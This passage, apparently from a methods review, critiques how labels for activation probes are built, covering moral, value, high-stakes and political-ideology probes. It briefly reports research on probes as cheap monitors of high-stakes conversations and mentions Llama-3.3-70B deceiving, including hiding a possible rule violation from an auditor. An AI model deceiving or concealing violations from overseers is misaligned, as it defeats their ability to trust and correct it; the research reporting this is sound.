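Random directions are also a very weak baseline. Real activations vary much more along some directions than others, and both datasets contrast short English sentences about misconduct with neutral text, so the vignette direction for care would probably have a cosine above 0.016 with Claude's direction for loyalty too. Showing that the datasets agree about care in particular requires comparing matched foundations with mismatched ones, but the study reports none of the 30 mismatched pairs across the two datasets.

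The study makes this comparison in its work on moral dilemmas, where it measured how much of the direction for, say, a conflict between care and authority could be built from the separate directions for care and authority. The share was 0.118. Random directions would give 0.001, but Reblitz-Richardson rejects that baseline because all moral directions have something in common. Reblitz-Richardson instead uses directions for foundations that play no part in the dilemma, which give 0.044. If the random baseline is misleading for dilemmas, it is surely misleading for the comparison between datasets too.

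Without the mismatched pairs, the next best evidence is how similar different foundations are within a single dataset. At layer 8, this similarity averaged 0.41 for Claude's sentences and 0.62 for the vignettes. The lowest vignette average at any layer was 0.42. On average, two different foundations from the same dataset were much more alike than the same foundation from two datasets. Some of this similarity is artificial because the foundations in each dataset had the same neutral baseline, which raises the cosine, as shown above. This shared baseline and the vignettes' uniform style look like better explanations for the high vignette figure than the small sample, which is the study's explanation, because independent noise in each average of five vignettes should make the directions less similar.

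In a rough model, each direction, scaled to length 1, is the sum of a part common to all the foundations in its dataset and a remainder of its own. The average cosine within a dataset is then about the square of the common part's length, which gives a length of about √0.62 = 0.79 for the vignettes and √0.41 = 0.64 for Claude's sentences. If the two common parts pointed the same way, any vignette direction would have a cosine of about 0.79 × 0.64 = 0.50 with any of Claude's, even for mismatched foundations with unrelated remainders. With the lowest vignette figure, it would still be about 0.41. The six observed cosines average 0.16. The layers don't match exactly and the model is crude, but the gap is large, so the common parts seem to be mostly different. They may reflect the wording of the vignettes and the style of Claude's sentences, with some moral content in both.

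This is harder to interpret because an average of five vignettes is very noisy in 4,096 dimensions, and noise alone would lower the cosine between two directions that were really identical. Noise could easily hide agreement about what distinguishes care from loyalty, but it's a weaker explanation for the mismatch in the common part, to which all 30 vignettes contribute. A simple way to measure its effect would be to compute a direction from five of Claude's care pairs, compare it with the direction from the other 35, and repeat this for many random choices of five. If those cosines were also around 0.2, the vignettes would match as well as five examples can, whereas cosines around 0.6 would mean that the datasets differ in substance.

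The study reports using a common neutral baseline and the same method for both datasets, but does not specify whether the neutral sentences used as negatives were the same. If they were, some of the similarity between the datasets came from those sentences, and the cosines of 0.07 to 0.21 overstate the agreement.

Both readings can be partly true, because two directions would have a small positive cosine if they shared a real concept but differences in style, noise and emphasis obscured it. The figures are too weak to show that each foundation has its own direction in the model which any good dataset would find. They also don't show that survey respondents and Claude disagree about care, since nobody has compared their judgements on the same texts. The Reddit comments would suit such a comparison because Trager and colleagues kept each annotator's labels. One could run both care probes on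 the comments that the five students disagreed about and see which students' labels each probe matches best.

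## Value labels produced by language models

Language models now supply many of the labels for probes, in three ways. A model can score texts by how strongly a value features in them. It can also write the examples itself, so that the instruction in its prompt becomes the label. When Claude wrote sentences about care and loyalty, for example, no person had to label them. Finally, a model's own choices can serve as labels, as when it picks one of two tasks and a probe learns to predict the pick. In practice, the same model often writes the examples and then scores them.

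### Ten values scored by GPT-4o

In *BACH-V*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) trained probes for ten values: patriotism, equality, integrity, cooperation, individualism, discipline, curiosity, courage, satiety and rest. They drew the list from existing taxonomies of values. For each value, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote 800 sentences of about 30 words each. Half had to concern the value and contain its name, and half had to be unrelated to it. One patriotism sentence is about uniting diverse populations under a shared national identity, while one unrelated sentence describes children playing by a pond at sunset.

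A model then explained each sentence in up to 80 words, and these explanations became the training texts. According to the study's main text, GPT-4o wrote the explanations, but according to the appendix, which includes an example by Qwen3-8B, each probed model wrote its own. If the appendix is right, each probe was trained on explanations of patriotism written by the model it probes and scored by GPT-4o.

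GPT-4o scored every word of every explanation from 0 to 6 for how strongly the word suggested the value in context. The prompt contained the value's name but no definition. In Qwen's explanation, "patriotism" got 6, "nation" got 4, and "loyalty" and "understand" each got 3.

Because the labels are scores, the probe is a regression. For a token with activation x(t), it predicts

ŷ(t) = max(0, w·x(t) + b)

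and training minimises the average of (y(t) − ŷ(t))² plus a penalty λ Σᵢ |wᵢ|, where y(t) is GPT-4o's score. The penalty pushes many of the weights towards zero, which makes the probe sparse. Zhang and colleagues trained one probe per value and layer on 720 explanations and held back 80. They did this for six open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and chose layers by how well the predictions correlated with GPT-4o's scores on the held-out explanations.

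To test whether each probe was specific to its value, they ran all ten probes on texts for all ten values and averaged the scores over tokens. A good patriotism probe, for example, should score higher on patriotism texts than on texts about rest. They used three kinds of text: the held-out explanations, descriptions of events, and the probed models' own reasoning about decisions. The event descriptions need not name the value. One for curiosity describes children spending hours deciphering a diary they found in an attic. These descriptions came partly from GPT-4o and partly from Wikipedia, Quora and CNN, after filtering for relevance. In all six models, and for all three kinds of text, scores were higher when the probe and text were for the same value.

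### What agreement with GPT-4o establishes

The event descriptions are the most informative test, because a probe that only recognised the word "patriotism" should do badly on them. The reasoning texts are weaker evidence, since the prompt told the models to analyse the content from the perspective of human values, which invited them to name a value. The mismatched pairs also make it unlikely that all ten probes detect some general quality of moral talk. So the activations of fairly small models contain enough information to predict which of ten values GPT-4o would associate with a text.

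The grid does not show whether GPT-4o's idea of patriotism matches anyone else's. If GPT-4o associated patriotism with civic unity and hardly at all with military service, its training scores, its held-out scores and the patriotism stories it wrote would all have that slant. The patriotism probe would still win every comparison, because patriotism on either definition is easy to tell from satiety. But it would miss many texts that someone who thinks of patriotism mainly as readiness to fight would call patriotic.

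A standard inequality shows how much is left open. Let r₁ be the correlation between the probe's scores and GPT-4o's, and r₂ the correlation between GPT-4o's scores and those of some group of people, all on the same texts. The correlation between the probe and the group must then lie between

r₁r₂ − √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²)) and r₁r₂ + √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²))

If a probe's scores correlate with GPT-4o's labels at r₁ = 0.9, and those labels correlate with a group's ratings at r₂ = 0.7 (both values are invented), the correlation between the probe and the group could be anywhere from 0.32 to 0.94. If the probe copied GPT-4o perfectly, it would agree with the group as well as GPT-4o does. Zhang and colleagues measured r₁ but report no ratings by people, so r₂ is unknown for every group.

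GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also rated the event texts on the same scale from 0 to 6, and their ratings correlated well with the probes' scores. This agreement makes it less likely that the probes learned quirks of GPT-4o. It is weaker evidence that the scores match people's judgments, because language models learn from overlapping text and may share a conception of courage or equality that many communities would reject.

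A human annotator could defend either label for some of the published examples. In one, a baker adds an extra bun to soldiers' orders because his own son is serving. Qwen3-8B's answer to whether the text is related to patriotism was no, but it changed to yes when Zhang and colleagues added the patriotism direction to the model's activations. Across events and decisions, adding a value's direction generally shifted answers towards that value, which is evidence that the models use these directions. It had no visible effect on the abstract explanations, where the models' answers were already close to certain. But the shift doesn't establish whether the baker's gesture was patriotic.

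### Who decides what counts as high stakes

Researchers who use "high stakes" as a category for monitoring conversations have to define what belongs in it. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) wanted a first filter that would use little compute and pass worrying conversations on to a more compute-intensive check. They define high-stakes interactions as contexts in which a language model's actions or outputs could have substantial real-world consequences, such as investment and medical advice. In the abstract, they refer instead to significant harm, which is narrower.

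The labelling prompt contained neither wording. McKenzie and colleagues told GPT-4o to use its prior knowledge to analyse whether a situation was high-stakes, and to rate the stakes and its own confidence from 1 to 10. They gave it no definition of "high-stakes". In the hate-speech experiment by Röttger and colleagues, even annotators who had a one-sentence definition fell back on their own views.

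The researchers' own ideas shaped the data earlier, through the prompts for the training texts. GPT-4o wrote pairs of situations, one high-stakes and one low-stakes, for a given subject, set of people and type of impact. There were 17 types of impact, including permanent harm, financial consequences and loss of reputation or trust. This list partly defined "high-stakes", though nobody presented it as a definition. Given permanent harm, teachers and students, and the environment, GPT-4o described a class that discovers a chemical plant dumping waste into the sea and, as the low-stakes situation, a class that is losing interest in its compost bin. It then wrote messages that someone in each situation might send to a language model, in four languages and several tones and lengths. About 8,000 of these messages made up the training set.

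McKenzie and colleagues discarded ambiguous texts, which they defined as those with a stakes score from 4 to 7 or a GPT-4o confidence score below 8. They labelled the remaining texts "low" if they scored from 1 to 3 and "high" if they scored from 8 to 10. For the evaluation texts, one passage gives the confidence cut-off as 6 and others give 8. One discarded message argues that honesty must prevail and that disclosing an error protects "our integrity" at the expense of a hollow achievement. How much is at stake there depends on how much one values integrity, so people with different values would probably rate the message differently.

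Dropping contested texts can move a probe's boundary, as in the earlier example with four texts. Here it leaves a wide gap in the middle of the scale, where no label constrains the boundary. A deployed monitor still has to score conversations that fall into that gap.

GPT-4o also labelled the six evaluation sets, which include real chats, medical reports and social media posts, and the same kind of filter removed their ambiguous cases. On these sets the probe, which weights and averages evidence from all the tokens in a conversation, reached a mean AUROC of 0.916. The texts differ greatly in style from the training data, so this score tests transfer, but it measures agreement with GPT-4o on conversations that GPT-4o found clear-cut.

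Unlike Zhang and colleagues, McKenzie and colleagues compared GPT-4o's labels with people's. The study's main contributors rated 20 texts from each evaluation set, with two raters per text. With all scores reduced to high or low, the two raters agreed on 77.6% of texts, while a rater and GPT-4o agreed on 86.7%. The team takes this as support for the labels.

With only two categories, two raters agree with each other whenever both match GPT-4o or both differ from it. If each matches GPT-4o with probability 0.867, independently of the other, they agree with each other with probability 0.867² + 0.133² = 0.769, which is almost the same as the observed 0.776. If the raters had shared some idea of high stakes that GPT-4o lacked, they would have differed from it on the same texts and agreed with each other more often. There is no sign of that, which counts in GPT-4o's favour.

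The researchers who rated the texts had all worked on the study, and their samples were small. Margins of error for individual datasets ranged from 6 to 21 percentage points. On Aya Redteaming, a collection of prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, the raters agreed with each other on 58% of texts and with GPT-4o on 75%. McKenzie and colleagues note that many of these cases call for cultural background knowledge. GPT-4o's labels are hardest to check on texts like these, where ratings from a few researchers are least informative.

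McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may simply have learned to replicate GPT-4o's interpretation. They argue that the labels are still useful because they correlate with some dangerous behaviour, but the evidence is mixed. Stakes scores correlated positively with deception by Llama-3.3-70B in some datasets, had no clear relation to it in others, and correlated negatively with it in one where the model could hide a possible rule violation from an auditor.

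The probe also learned some cruder associations. It flagged a question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors", and stopped flagging it once the researchers deleted "emergency". They had tried to prevent this by removing texts with telltale words, but a classifier that only counts words still got 88.9% of their training labels right.

### Stories written for 1,036 concepts

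When a model writes the examples, a researcher can put a very short definition in the prompt. In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) built directions for 1,036 concepts that they consider relevant to AI safety. They paired each concept with a named opposite, or antagonist, such as truthfulness with lying, loyalty with betrayal, and altruism with egoism. The only human input for each pair was one or two sentences of guidance, which the researchers drafted with help from language models and then finalised. For "genuine goal pursuit" against "reward hacking", the guidance describes one agent who works towards the intended objective and another who exploits the reward system for credit.

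Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash turned the guidance into stories. For each set-up they wrote one story for the concept and one for its antagonist, keeping the characters and circumstances the same. With five languages and ten genres, this came to 1,000 stories for each side of each pair, or about two million in total, at a cost of roughly $500. The researchers then ran the stories through six models with 8 or 9 billion parameters and took differences in means.

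Scherbakov and colleagues explain why they gave each concept a specific antagonist. Contrasting calm with the average of many other emotions, most of them negative, largely produces a direction from unpleasant to pleasant, while contrasting it with anxiety produces something more specific. By the same reasoning, a loyalty direction built against betrayal should differ from one built against independence of mind. Someone who considers blind loyalty a vice might prefer the second contrast, but the released directions were built only from the contrasts the researchers chose.

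To check reliability, they split the stories for each pair into two halves, each with 500 stories per side, and computed a direction from each half. The median cosine between the two directions was 0.994 to 0.995 in the three models they report. With smaller samples, the cosine between two independently computed directions fell to 0.91 to 0.93 at 128 stories per side and 0.39 to 0.47 at 8. Even the directions computed from 8 stories per side separated held-out stories with an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.93.

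These figures fit a simple rule. If each story adds independent noise, two directions from N stories per side should have a cosine of about N/(N + k), where k depends on how noisy the stories are. With k = 10.6, the cosine is 0.43 for 8 stories and 0.92 for 128. For unequal samples N and M, the expected cosine is √(N/(N + k) · M/(M + k)), which is about 0.50 for 5 and 40 examples with the same k. The cosines between directions from the survey vignettes and from Claude's moral sentences were much lower, at 0.07 to 0.21, though those texts were single sentences and the model was different.

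Moral concepts were among those that needed the most stories to give a stable direction. In all three models, truthfulness against lying, loyalty against betrayal and altruism against egoism were in the slowest 5% to converge, and at least six of the seven pairs about classical moral dilemmas were in the slowest third. The main predictor of slow convergence was similar vocabulary in the two sets of stories. A researcher who generates a few dozen examples per concept can therefore expect a less stable direction for loyalty than for, say, formality.

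However, a split-half check measures only sampling noise. One can think of a direction as the sum of the concept, the habits of whoever wrote the examples, and noise. More stories reduce the noise, but both halves share the writers' habits, the definition, and the antagonist. If the two generators consistently depicted loyalty in a strange way, the halves would still agree at 0.99.

Scherbakov and colleagues compared directions from one generator's stories with directions from the other's. The median cosine was about 0.87, lower than when they held out a language (about 0.95) or a genre (0.92). At a cosine of 0.87, about a quarter of the squared length of one generator's direction is perpendicular to the other's. Classification was still nearly as accurate, with a median AUROC of 0.993 to 0.998 on the other generator's stories. Both generators worked from the same guidance, though, so the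 comparison doesn't show what would happen if someone else had written the definitions.

The researchers also looked for the concepts in real chats and web pages. They ranked texts by how far their tokens pointed along each direction and kept up to 128 candidates for each side. People had written most of these texts, but another model, gpt-oss-120b, again judged whether the marked passages expressed the concept. All 1,036 pairs had at least one confirmed example, and between 920 and 953, depending on the model, had at least 64.

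### The same prompts given to two writers

Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) test the writer's influence in more detail in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*. They studied a reward model, which is a language model trained to predict which of two responses people will prefer. They used many users' choices from two datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, to compute a direction in the model's activations for the preferences that users share. To interpret this direction, they measured its cosine with directions for eleven named concepts, including helpfulness, confidence and safety. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the contrasting responses used to derive the concept directions.

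Eldagla and colleagues then checked how much the concept directions depended on which model wrote the examples. For six concepts, they had two models write contrasting responses from identical prompts and compared the resulting directions. They don't name the models beside the results, but the pair is probably Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, since they report elsewhere using the first for one set of concepts and the second for another. To see how much disagreement noise alone would cause, they also split each model's examples in half and compared the directions from the two halves.

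| Concept | Cosine between the two writers | Cosine between halves, for each writer |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | −0.248 | 0.850 and 0.945 |
| Confidence | 0.758 | 0.972 and 0.952 |
| Fluency | 0.775 | 0.971 and 0.942 |
| Diversity | 0.831 | 0.956 and 0.986 |
| Formatting | 0.930 | 0.990 and 0.981 |
| Creativity | 0.953 | 0.961 and 0.981 |
| Mean | 0.667 | about 0.95 |

Noise accounts for little of the disagreement between writers. A rough correction for noise is to divide the cosine between writers by the square root of the product of the two split-half cosines. This overcorrects, because each half has only half the data, but it still raises the cosine for confidence only from 0.76 to 0.79. The exception is creativity, whose cosine of 0.953 is close to what noise alone would produce.

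For repetition, the two directions point in partly opposite ways, although Eldagla and colleagues inspected both sets of texts and found them correct. The split-half check for repetition looked respectable, so a researcher with only one writer would have had no warning. Excluding repetition raises the mean cosine to 0.85, close to the median of 0.87 that Scherbakov and colleagues found with different writers and far more text. Changing the writer usually seems to reduce agreement between directions modestly, but for an occasional concept the directions do not agree at all. Scherbakov and colleagues report medians, which would not reveal such failures among their 1,036 pairs.

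Some of the conclusions about the reward model held when the writer changed. With the original texts, the shared preference direction aligned more closely with seven of the eleven concepts than random directions would, though all the alignments were small, at 0.08 or less. With the second writer's texts, the order of the concepts stayed the same, but diversity dropped below the threshold for significance. The sign for repetition was also unstable. The change did not affect findings that don't involve concept texts. For example, the shared direction correctly predicted 70.5% of held-out choices on Community Alignment and 63.3% on PRISM, compared with 63.6% and 59.0% for the reward model's original output.

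The inequality for correlations also holds for cosines, and it shows why such small alignments are fragile. The shared direction had a cosine of 0.077 with the first confidence direction, and the two confidence directions had a cosine of 0.758 with each other. From those two numbers alone, the shared direction's cosine with the second confidence direction could be anywhere from −0.59 to 0.71. The true value is unlikely to be near either end, but it would have to be measured directly.

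Eldagla and colleagues recommend that researchers either fix and report the generating model or average the concept direction over several generators. Reporting the generator shows readers that the direction depends on it but does not reduce that dependence. Averaging does reduce it when the generators' directions roughly agree. The average of two unit vectors with cosine c has a cosine of √((1 + c)/2) with each of them, which is 0.91 for c = 0.667. For repetition it is only 0.61, so the average would not closely resemble either generator's direction, and it would make more sense to find out how the texts differ.

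The six concepts are mostly matters of style, and the directions come from a single reward model, so the figures can't be carried over to fairness or harm. Values would probably be no more stable, since two writers have much more room to disagree about fairness than about formatting. Among Claude's eleven directions in the study, "safety" and "values" had a cosine of 0.98, so a "values" probe built from these texts would be nearly the same as a "safety" probe. The cosine between the two writers was lower than this for every concept in the table.

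### Training without labels

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) uses no labels during training. Collin Burns, Haotian Ye, Dan Klein and Jacob Steinhardt introduced it in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) as a way to find what a model treats as true. It relies on the rule that exactly one of a statement and its negation is true.

The method starts from a set of yes-or-no questions. Each becomes a pair of texts, x⁺ with the answer "yes" and x⁻ with the answer "no". The researcher records the model's activations for both and subtracts the average "yes" activation from all the "yes" texts and the average "no" activation from all the "no" texts. Without this step, a probe could satisfy the training objective just by detecting the word "yes". A linear probe then turns each activation into a probability p, and training minimises the average over all pairs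 of

[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that always outputs ½ would meet that condition, so the second term penalises outputs near ½. After training, the probe's answer to a question is the average of p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻), and an average above ½ counts as "yes".

No annotator has said which answers are right, and the objective doesn't single out truth. Any rule that picks exactly one text from each pair has a loss of zero. Take the question "Is it harmless to mock a colleague in a meeting?" Group X from the four-text example, which counts only injury, would answer "yes", and group Y, which also counts disrespect, would answer "no". Both sets of answers are consistent, so the objective doesn't favour either. A CCS probe ends up closer to whichever pattern is easier to find in the activations, and that depends partly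 on the questions the researcher chose.

The method also doesn't determine which end of the direction means "yes". If a probe's two probabilities add up to 1 for every pair, replacing p with 1 − p throughout gives the same loss. Someone has to choose the "yes" end by checking a few cases with known answers. This is quick for factual questions, but for moral ones the choice depends on that person's judgement and affects everything the probe classifies.

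Polarity-Aware CCS, a variant from 2025, applies the idea to harmful and safe statements. It tests whether the probe's readings reverse when a statement's polarity does, for example when "not" is added. As a control, it replaces the negation with a meaningless marker, which helps to show whether the model's activations reflect the meaning of "not" or only the presence of an extra word. This is a useful check of consistency, but people still decide which statement in each pair is harmful. That is easy for "You should poison the well" and its negation, but for "You should report your brother to the police" the label depends on whether they put the law or family loyalty first, and the probe's readings could reverse perfectly under either labelling.

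### Choices as labels

Revealed preferences also avoid a judgement about meaning, because the labels come from a model's behaviour and nobody has to decide whether a task is good. A researcher offers a model two tasks, such as writing a poem and correcting a spreadsheet, and records which one it picks. After many such choices, the researcher fits a utility uᵢ to each task i, so that the model picks i over j with probability σ(uᵢ − uⱼ). This is the Bradley–Terry model, which Eldagla and colleagues use for people's choices between responses. A linear probe then learns to predict a task's utility from the language model's activations as it reads the task.

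People still choose the menu of tasks, and their choice can change the probe completely. Suppose that a model's utilities depend on two features of a task, and that harmfulness lowers utility by 3 while creativity raises it by 1. If the menu contains all four combinations of these features, the probe direction is (−3, 1)/√10, which mostly reflects harmfulness. If every task is harmless, the direction is (0, 1), which reflects only creativity and has a cosine of 0.32 with the first. If the creative tasks are also the only harmful ones, such as writing propaganda, the probe cannot separate the features. The smallest weights that fit the data then give (−1, −1)/√2, so creativity appears to lower utility. As with the two violation probes earlier, each probe could be perfectly accurate on its own menu, so accuracy would not reveal the difference.

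For the decision tests in *BACH-V*, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o write scenarios with two options. Their instructions required one option to reflect the value being tested and neither to have obvious negative moral connotations. In a scenario for integrity, a person can keep a promise to help a friend prepare for an interview, or stay at work for a meeting that could lead to a promotion. The probed model chooses between the options, but GPT-4o decided that keeping the promise was the one that showed integrity.

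## Left and right labelled from American politics

Researchers can label political left and right without asking anyone to judge a text. The US Congress publishes its members' votes, which political scientists use to place each member on a line from liberal to conservative. Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, trained probes to predict these positions. The labels still follow a convention, because they use a single line as the category scheme and the votes of one legislature's members instead of annotators' judgments.

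### Ideology scores from roll-call votes

The scores, known as DW-NOMINATE, come from a method that Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal developed. Its premise, as Nourji (2026), in *Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, explains, is that legislators who consistently vote together probably have similar views. The method gives every legislator a position and chooses the positions that best reproduce the recorded votes. In a simplified version with one dimension, a legislator at position x votes for a bill with probability

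P(yea) = Φ(β[e^(−(x − a)²/2) − e^(−(x − b)²/2)])

Here a is the position of the outcome if the bill passes, b is the position if it fails, and β measures how closely legislators' votes follow their positions. The cumulative normal distribution, Φ, turns the result into a probability. A legislator nearer to a than to b will probably vote yes.

The method uses only the legislators' votes, not the content of the bills. Suppose Adams votes for two bills, Baker only for the second, and Clark for neither. The order Adams, Baker, Clark fits these votes, and so does the reverse, so someone has to decide which end to call liberal. A third bill that all three support would not help to rank them, because it fits any order.

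A score therefore describes where a member stands relative to colleagues on the questions that divided Congress. Kim and colleagues used the first dimension, which runs from −1 for the most liberal to 1 for the most conservative. They left out the second dimension, which captures other divisions, such as regional or racial ones. Zero on the first dimension is roughly the middle of US congressional politics, and politicians in other countries might consider that point well to the left or right.

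### Predicting a score from a name

Kim and colleagues used the 552 people with scores for the 116th Congress (2019 to 2021), including the president and members who joined partway through. For each person, they gave a model a short prompt that asked for a statement by that politician and began the answer with "In 2019, [name] said that". They recorded the activations at that point, before the model had written any of the statement, so the probe's input contained little beyond what the model associates with the name.

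Kim and colleagues probed attention heads, the components in each layer that bring in information from earlier tokens. Llama-2-7b-chat has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so they trained 1,024 probes. Each probe was a regression that predicted the legislators' scores, like the probes in *BACH-V*, but with a penalty on the squared weights, which keeps the weights small without pushing many of them to zero. They trained on half of the legislators and tested on the other half, then swapped the halves. They evaluated the probes by Spearman correlation, which is 1 if the predicted and actual rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated.

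The best single heads reached 0.854 in Llama-2, 0.846 in Mistral-7b-instruct and 0.861 in Vicuna-7b. Averaging the predictions of the best 32 heads raised these figures to 0.870, 0.864 and 0.885. More flexible, non-linear probes did about equally well. With randomly shuffled scores, the best heads reached only about 0.15.

Much of this success could come from separating the two parties. Suppose the parties are of equal size and their scores do not overlap, which is roughly true of recent Congresses. A probe that separates the parties perfectly but orders the members of each party at random would have a correlation of 0.75. If its rankings within each party correlate with the true ones at r, the overall correlation is 0.75 + 0.25r. An overall correlation of 0.87 implies an r of about 0.5. The probes seem to distinguish moderate from more extreme members of the same party, but much less accurately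 than they rank legislators overall.

*The Neutral Mask* (2026) uses party directly as the label. Its probes learned to separate Republicans from Democrats using 190,491 tweets by members of Congress, and the AUROC was 0.935 at layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. A member's tweet about a local bridge would get the same label as their tweet about abortion, because the label is the member's party.

### News outlets and steered essays

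Kim and colleagues tested their probes, without retraining, on 400 US news outlets, replacing the legislator's name in the prompt with the outlet's. They compared the results with slant ratings from Ad Fontes Media, which has at least three analysts score each article, with left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning analysts equally represented. The correlations were 0.798 for Llama-2, 0.764 for Mistral and 0.720 for Vicuna. A probe that had only memorised facts about legislators should fail this test, so the results are good evidence that the probes learned something more general than a list of voting scores, although Congress and the American media divide along similar lines.

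Kim and colleagues also added the probe directions to the activations while the models wrote 1,134 short essays on nine issues, including immigration, abortion and gun control. GPT-4o rated the slant of each essay. On a sample of 21 essays, its ratings agreed closely with the average rating from ten US residents (three Democrats, three Republicans and four independents). The strength and direction of the intervention correlated with the rated slant at 0.607 in Llama-2, 0.396 in Mistral and 0.381 in Vicuna. The effect was most reliable for immigration and abortion.

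When steered towards the conservative end of the direction, Llama-2 produced text that defended the "biblical definition of marriage" and called for immigration policy based on freedom and liberty rather than "socialism or globalism". Religion, nationalism and opposition to socialism often go together on the American right, so a direction fitted to American scores is likely to combine all three. In *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, Zhang (2025) examined how well such directions work in other political tasks. According to Nourji, the direction worked for detecting bias but not for simulating how people vote.

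### Parties and parliaments outside the United States

Kim and colleagues also applied the Llama-2 probes to 411 parties in other countries and compared the results with left–right scores from the Manifesto Project, which analyses parties' election programmes. The overall correlation was 0.531. It was 0.920 in New Zealand, 0.916 in Australia, 0.883 in Canada and 0.845 in the United Kingdom, but some other countries had weak or even negative correlations. Each country has few parties, so the national figures are imprecise.

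The countries with high correlations are mainly English-speaking. Their politics may resemble America's, or the model may have been trained on more text about their parties. Nourji trained new probes on European labels, which helps separate these explanations. The political scientists Simon Hix, Abdul Noury and Gérard Roland had applied the NOMINATE method to votes in the European Parliament, which gave Nourji scores for 695 members who served between 1999 and 2004. The table shows the correlation for the best head in each model.

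| Labels | Llama-2 | Llama-3.1 | Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Congress, 2019–2021 | 0.854 | 0.881 | 0.833 |
| US Congress, three terms in 1999–2005 | 0.828–0.839 | 0.866–0.874 | 0.798–0.813 |
| European Parliament, 1999–2004 | 0.415 | 0.667 | 0.458 |
| US Congress, 2019–2021, name-reversal task | 0.771 | 0.682 | 0.692 |

The European probes were much less accurate, even though they did not have to rely on an American definition of left and right. Probes for Congresses of the same period did well, so the age of the data is not the main reason. The models may know less about individual European members, or their activations may reflect the European left–right line less clearly. When Nourji asked the models only to spell American politicians' names backwards, the probes still predicted ideology fairly well. Much of the signal therefore comes from the name, which makes the probes less accurate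 for little-known politicians.

The heads that best predicted American ideology also tended to be the best for European ideology, with rank correlations of 0.85 to 0.92. Nourji interprets this as a partly shared structure. But the correlations only compare how informative the heads are, and the American and European directions within the same head could still be quite different. For the earlier Congresses, Nourji trained new probes for each one, so their similar accuracy doesn't show that a direction from 2019 would rank the members of 1999 correctly.

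### A position on different sides in two countries

Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, use health care to show how national context affects the labels. They class the universal health care that some European countries provide as economically left-leaning, and the mainly private provision in the United States as right-leaning. By this definition, "our health-care system should stay as it is" is right-leaning when an American says it and left-leaning when someone in a country with universal care does.

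The problem remains even if both speakers defend the same policy, such as a state guarantee of health care for everyone. In the United States, this view would put a politician on the left. In a parliament where every large party accepts universal care, members would rarely vote against each other on it, and unanimous votes don't affect roll-call scores. A member could therefore hold the view and still be at the right-hand end of that parliament's scale.

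A single left-right line can also misplace combinations of views that are rare in the country it comes from. Hu and colleagues cite the Political Compass website's example of France's National Front, which is usually described as far right but supported left-leaning economic policies. Suppose a model's activations have one entry for economics, from −1 for equality to 1 for the market, and another for nationalism, also from −1 to 1. If the two American parties are at (−1, −1) and (1, 1), the direction from left to right is (1, 1)/√2. A party at (−1, 1), which combines economic equality with nationalism, scores 0. The American probe would score it as centrist, a French voter might call it far right, and a probe for economics alone would place it on the left.

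### Four axes instead of one

Hu and colleagues criticise Kim and colleagues for using a single axis and replace it with four. They took opposing concepts, such as equality and market, from the 8values quiz, an online political test, and assigned one side of each pair to the left and the other to the right. They collected 970 headlines on 17 topics from the news site AllSides. For each headline, they prompted GPT-4o to write statements in the role of a left- or right-leaning assistant that supported a particular concept. This produced about 10,000 statements, each labelled with the viewpoint given in its prompt.

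The table shows the axes with some of their topics, and the highest accuracy that a linear probe reached in any layer of Llama3-8B.

| Axis | Left end | Right end | Topics include | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | Equality | Market | Taxes, jobs, banking | 98.7% |
| Diplomatic | Globe | Nation | Immigration, foreign policy | 99.1% |
| Civil | Liberty | Authority | Guns, abortion, free speech | 91.6% |
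| Society | Progress | Tradition | Religion, education, LGBTQ issues | 96.5% |

Hu and colleagues tested eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and compared three ways of finding the directions. Averaged over the four axes, accuracy was 92% to 96% for logistic regression, depending on the model, and 64% to 92% for difference in means. The third method takes the direction along which the differences between paired left and right statements vary most. Its accuracy ranged from 50% (chance) to 84%.

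With this third method, the directions for economic equality and civil authority had a similarity of 0.85 at layer 8 of Llama3-8B and −0.17 at layer 28. Hu and colleagues interpret this drop as the model resolving an earlier confusion between left and right. But the similarity at layer 8 may reflect meaning or vocabulary that the two concepts share. The terms for equality include "planned economy" and those for authority include "centralization", both of which imply a more powerful state. "Regulation" is on both lists, as a left-leaning term for the economy and a right-leaning one for civil matters. The similarity counts as confusion only if equality and authority belong on opposite sides.

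The four probes also kept their accuracy on statements based on the 8values questionnaire and a quiz from AllSides, while a probe trained on a single left–right axis became less accurate. This suggests that the separate axes capture distinctions that a single axis misses. The test somewhat favours the four probes, though, because the concepts that define their axes also came from 8values.

Another option is to drop the single left-right axis. *Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs* (Cintas, Rateike and colleagues, 2025) uses statements that a language model had labelled as matching a liberal viewpoint or not, and separately as matching a conservative one or not. "Women should be subservient to men" doesn't match the liberal viewpoint, but that doesn't make it conservative. A single axis can't make this distinction, because moving away from one end means moving towards the other.

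### Whether four axes are less American

Four axes solve the problem of the National Front, which would score as left-leaning on economics and right-leaning on nationalism. But the new axes keep most of the dependence on American politics. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the AllSides headlines are mainly US news, which may pull the directions towards American concepts. They suspect this is one reason the models sometimes resisted steering on health care, and suggest accounting for nationality in future work.

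More varied headlines would help, but someone would still have to decide which end of each axis is left. The civil axis puts liberty on the left and includes guns as a topic. In the United States, however, it is mainly the right that demands the freedom to own guns. An instruction to be left-leaning and support liberty is therefore conflicting when the headline is about guns, and whatever GPT-4o wrote was labelled left. Conflicts like this may be part of the reason the civil axis had the lowest linear-probe accuracy in all eight models. Researchers who want more broadly based axes can use international value surveys, though these have their own conventions.

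### When an American scale is the right label

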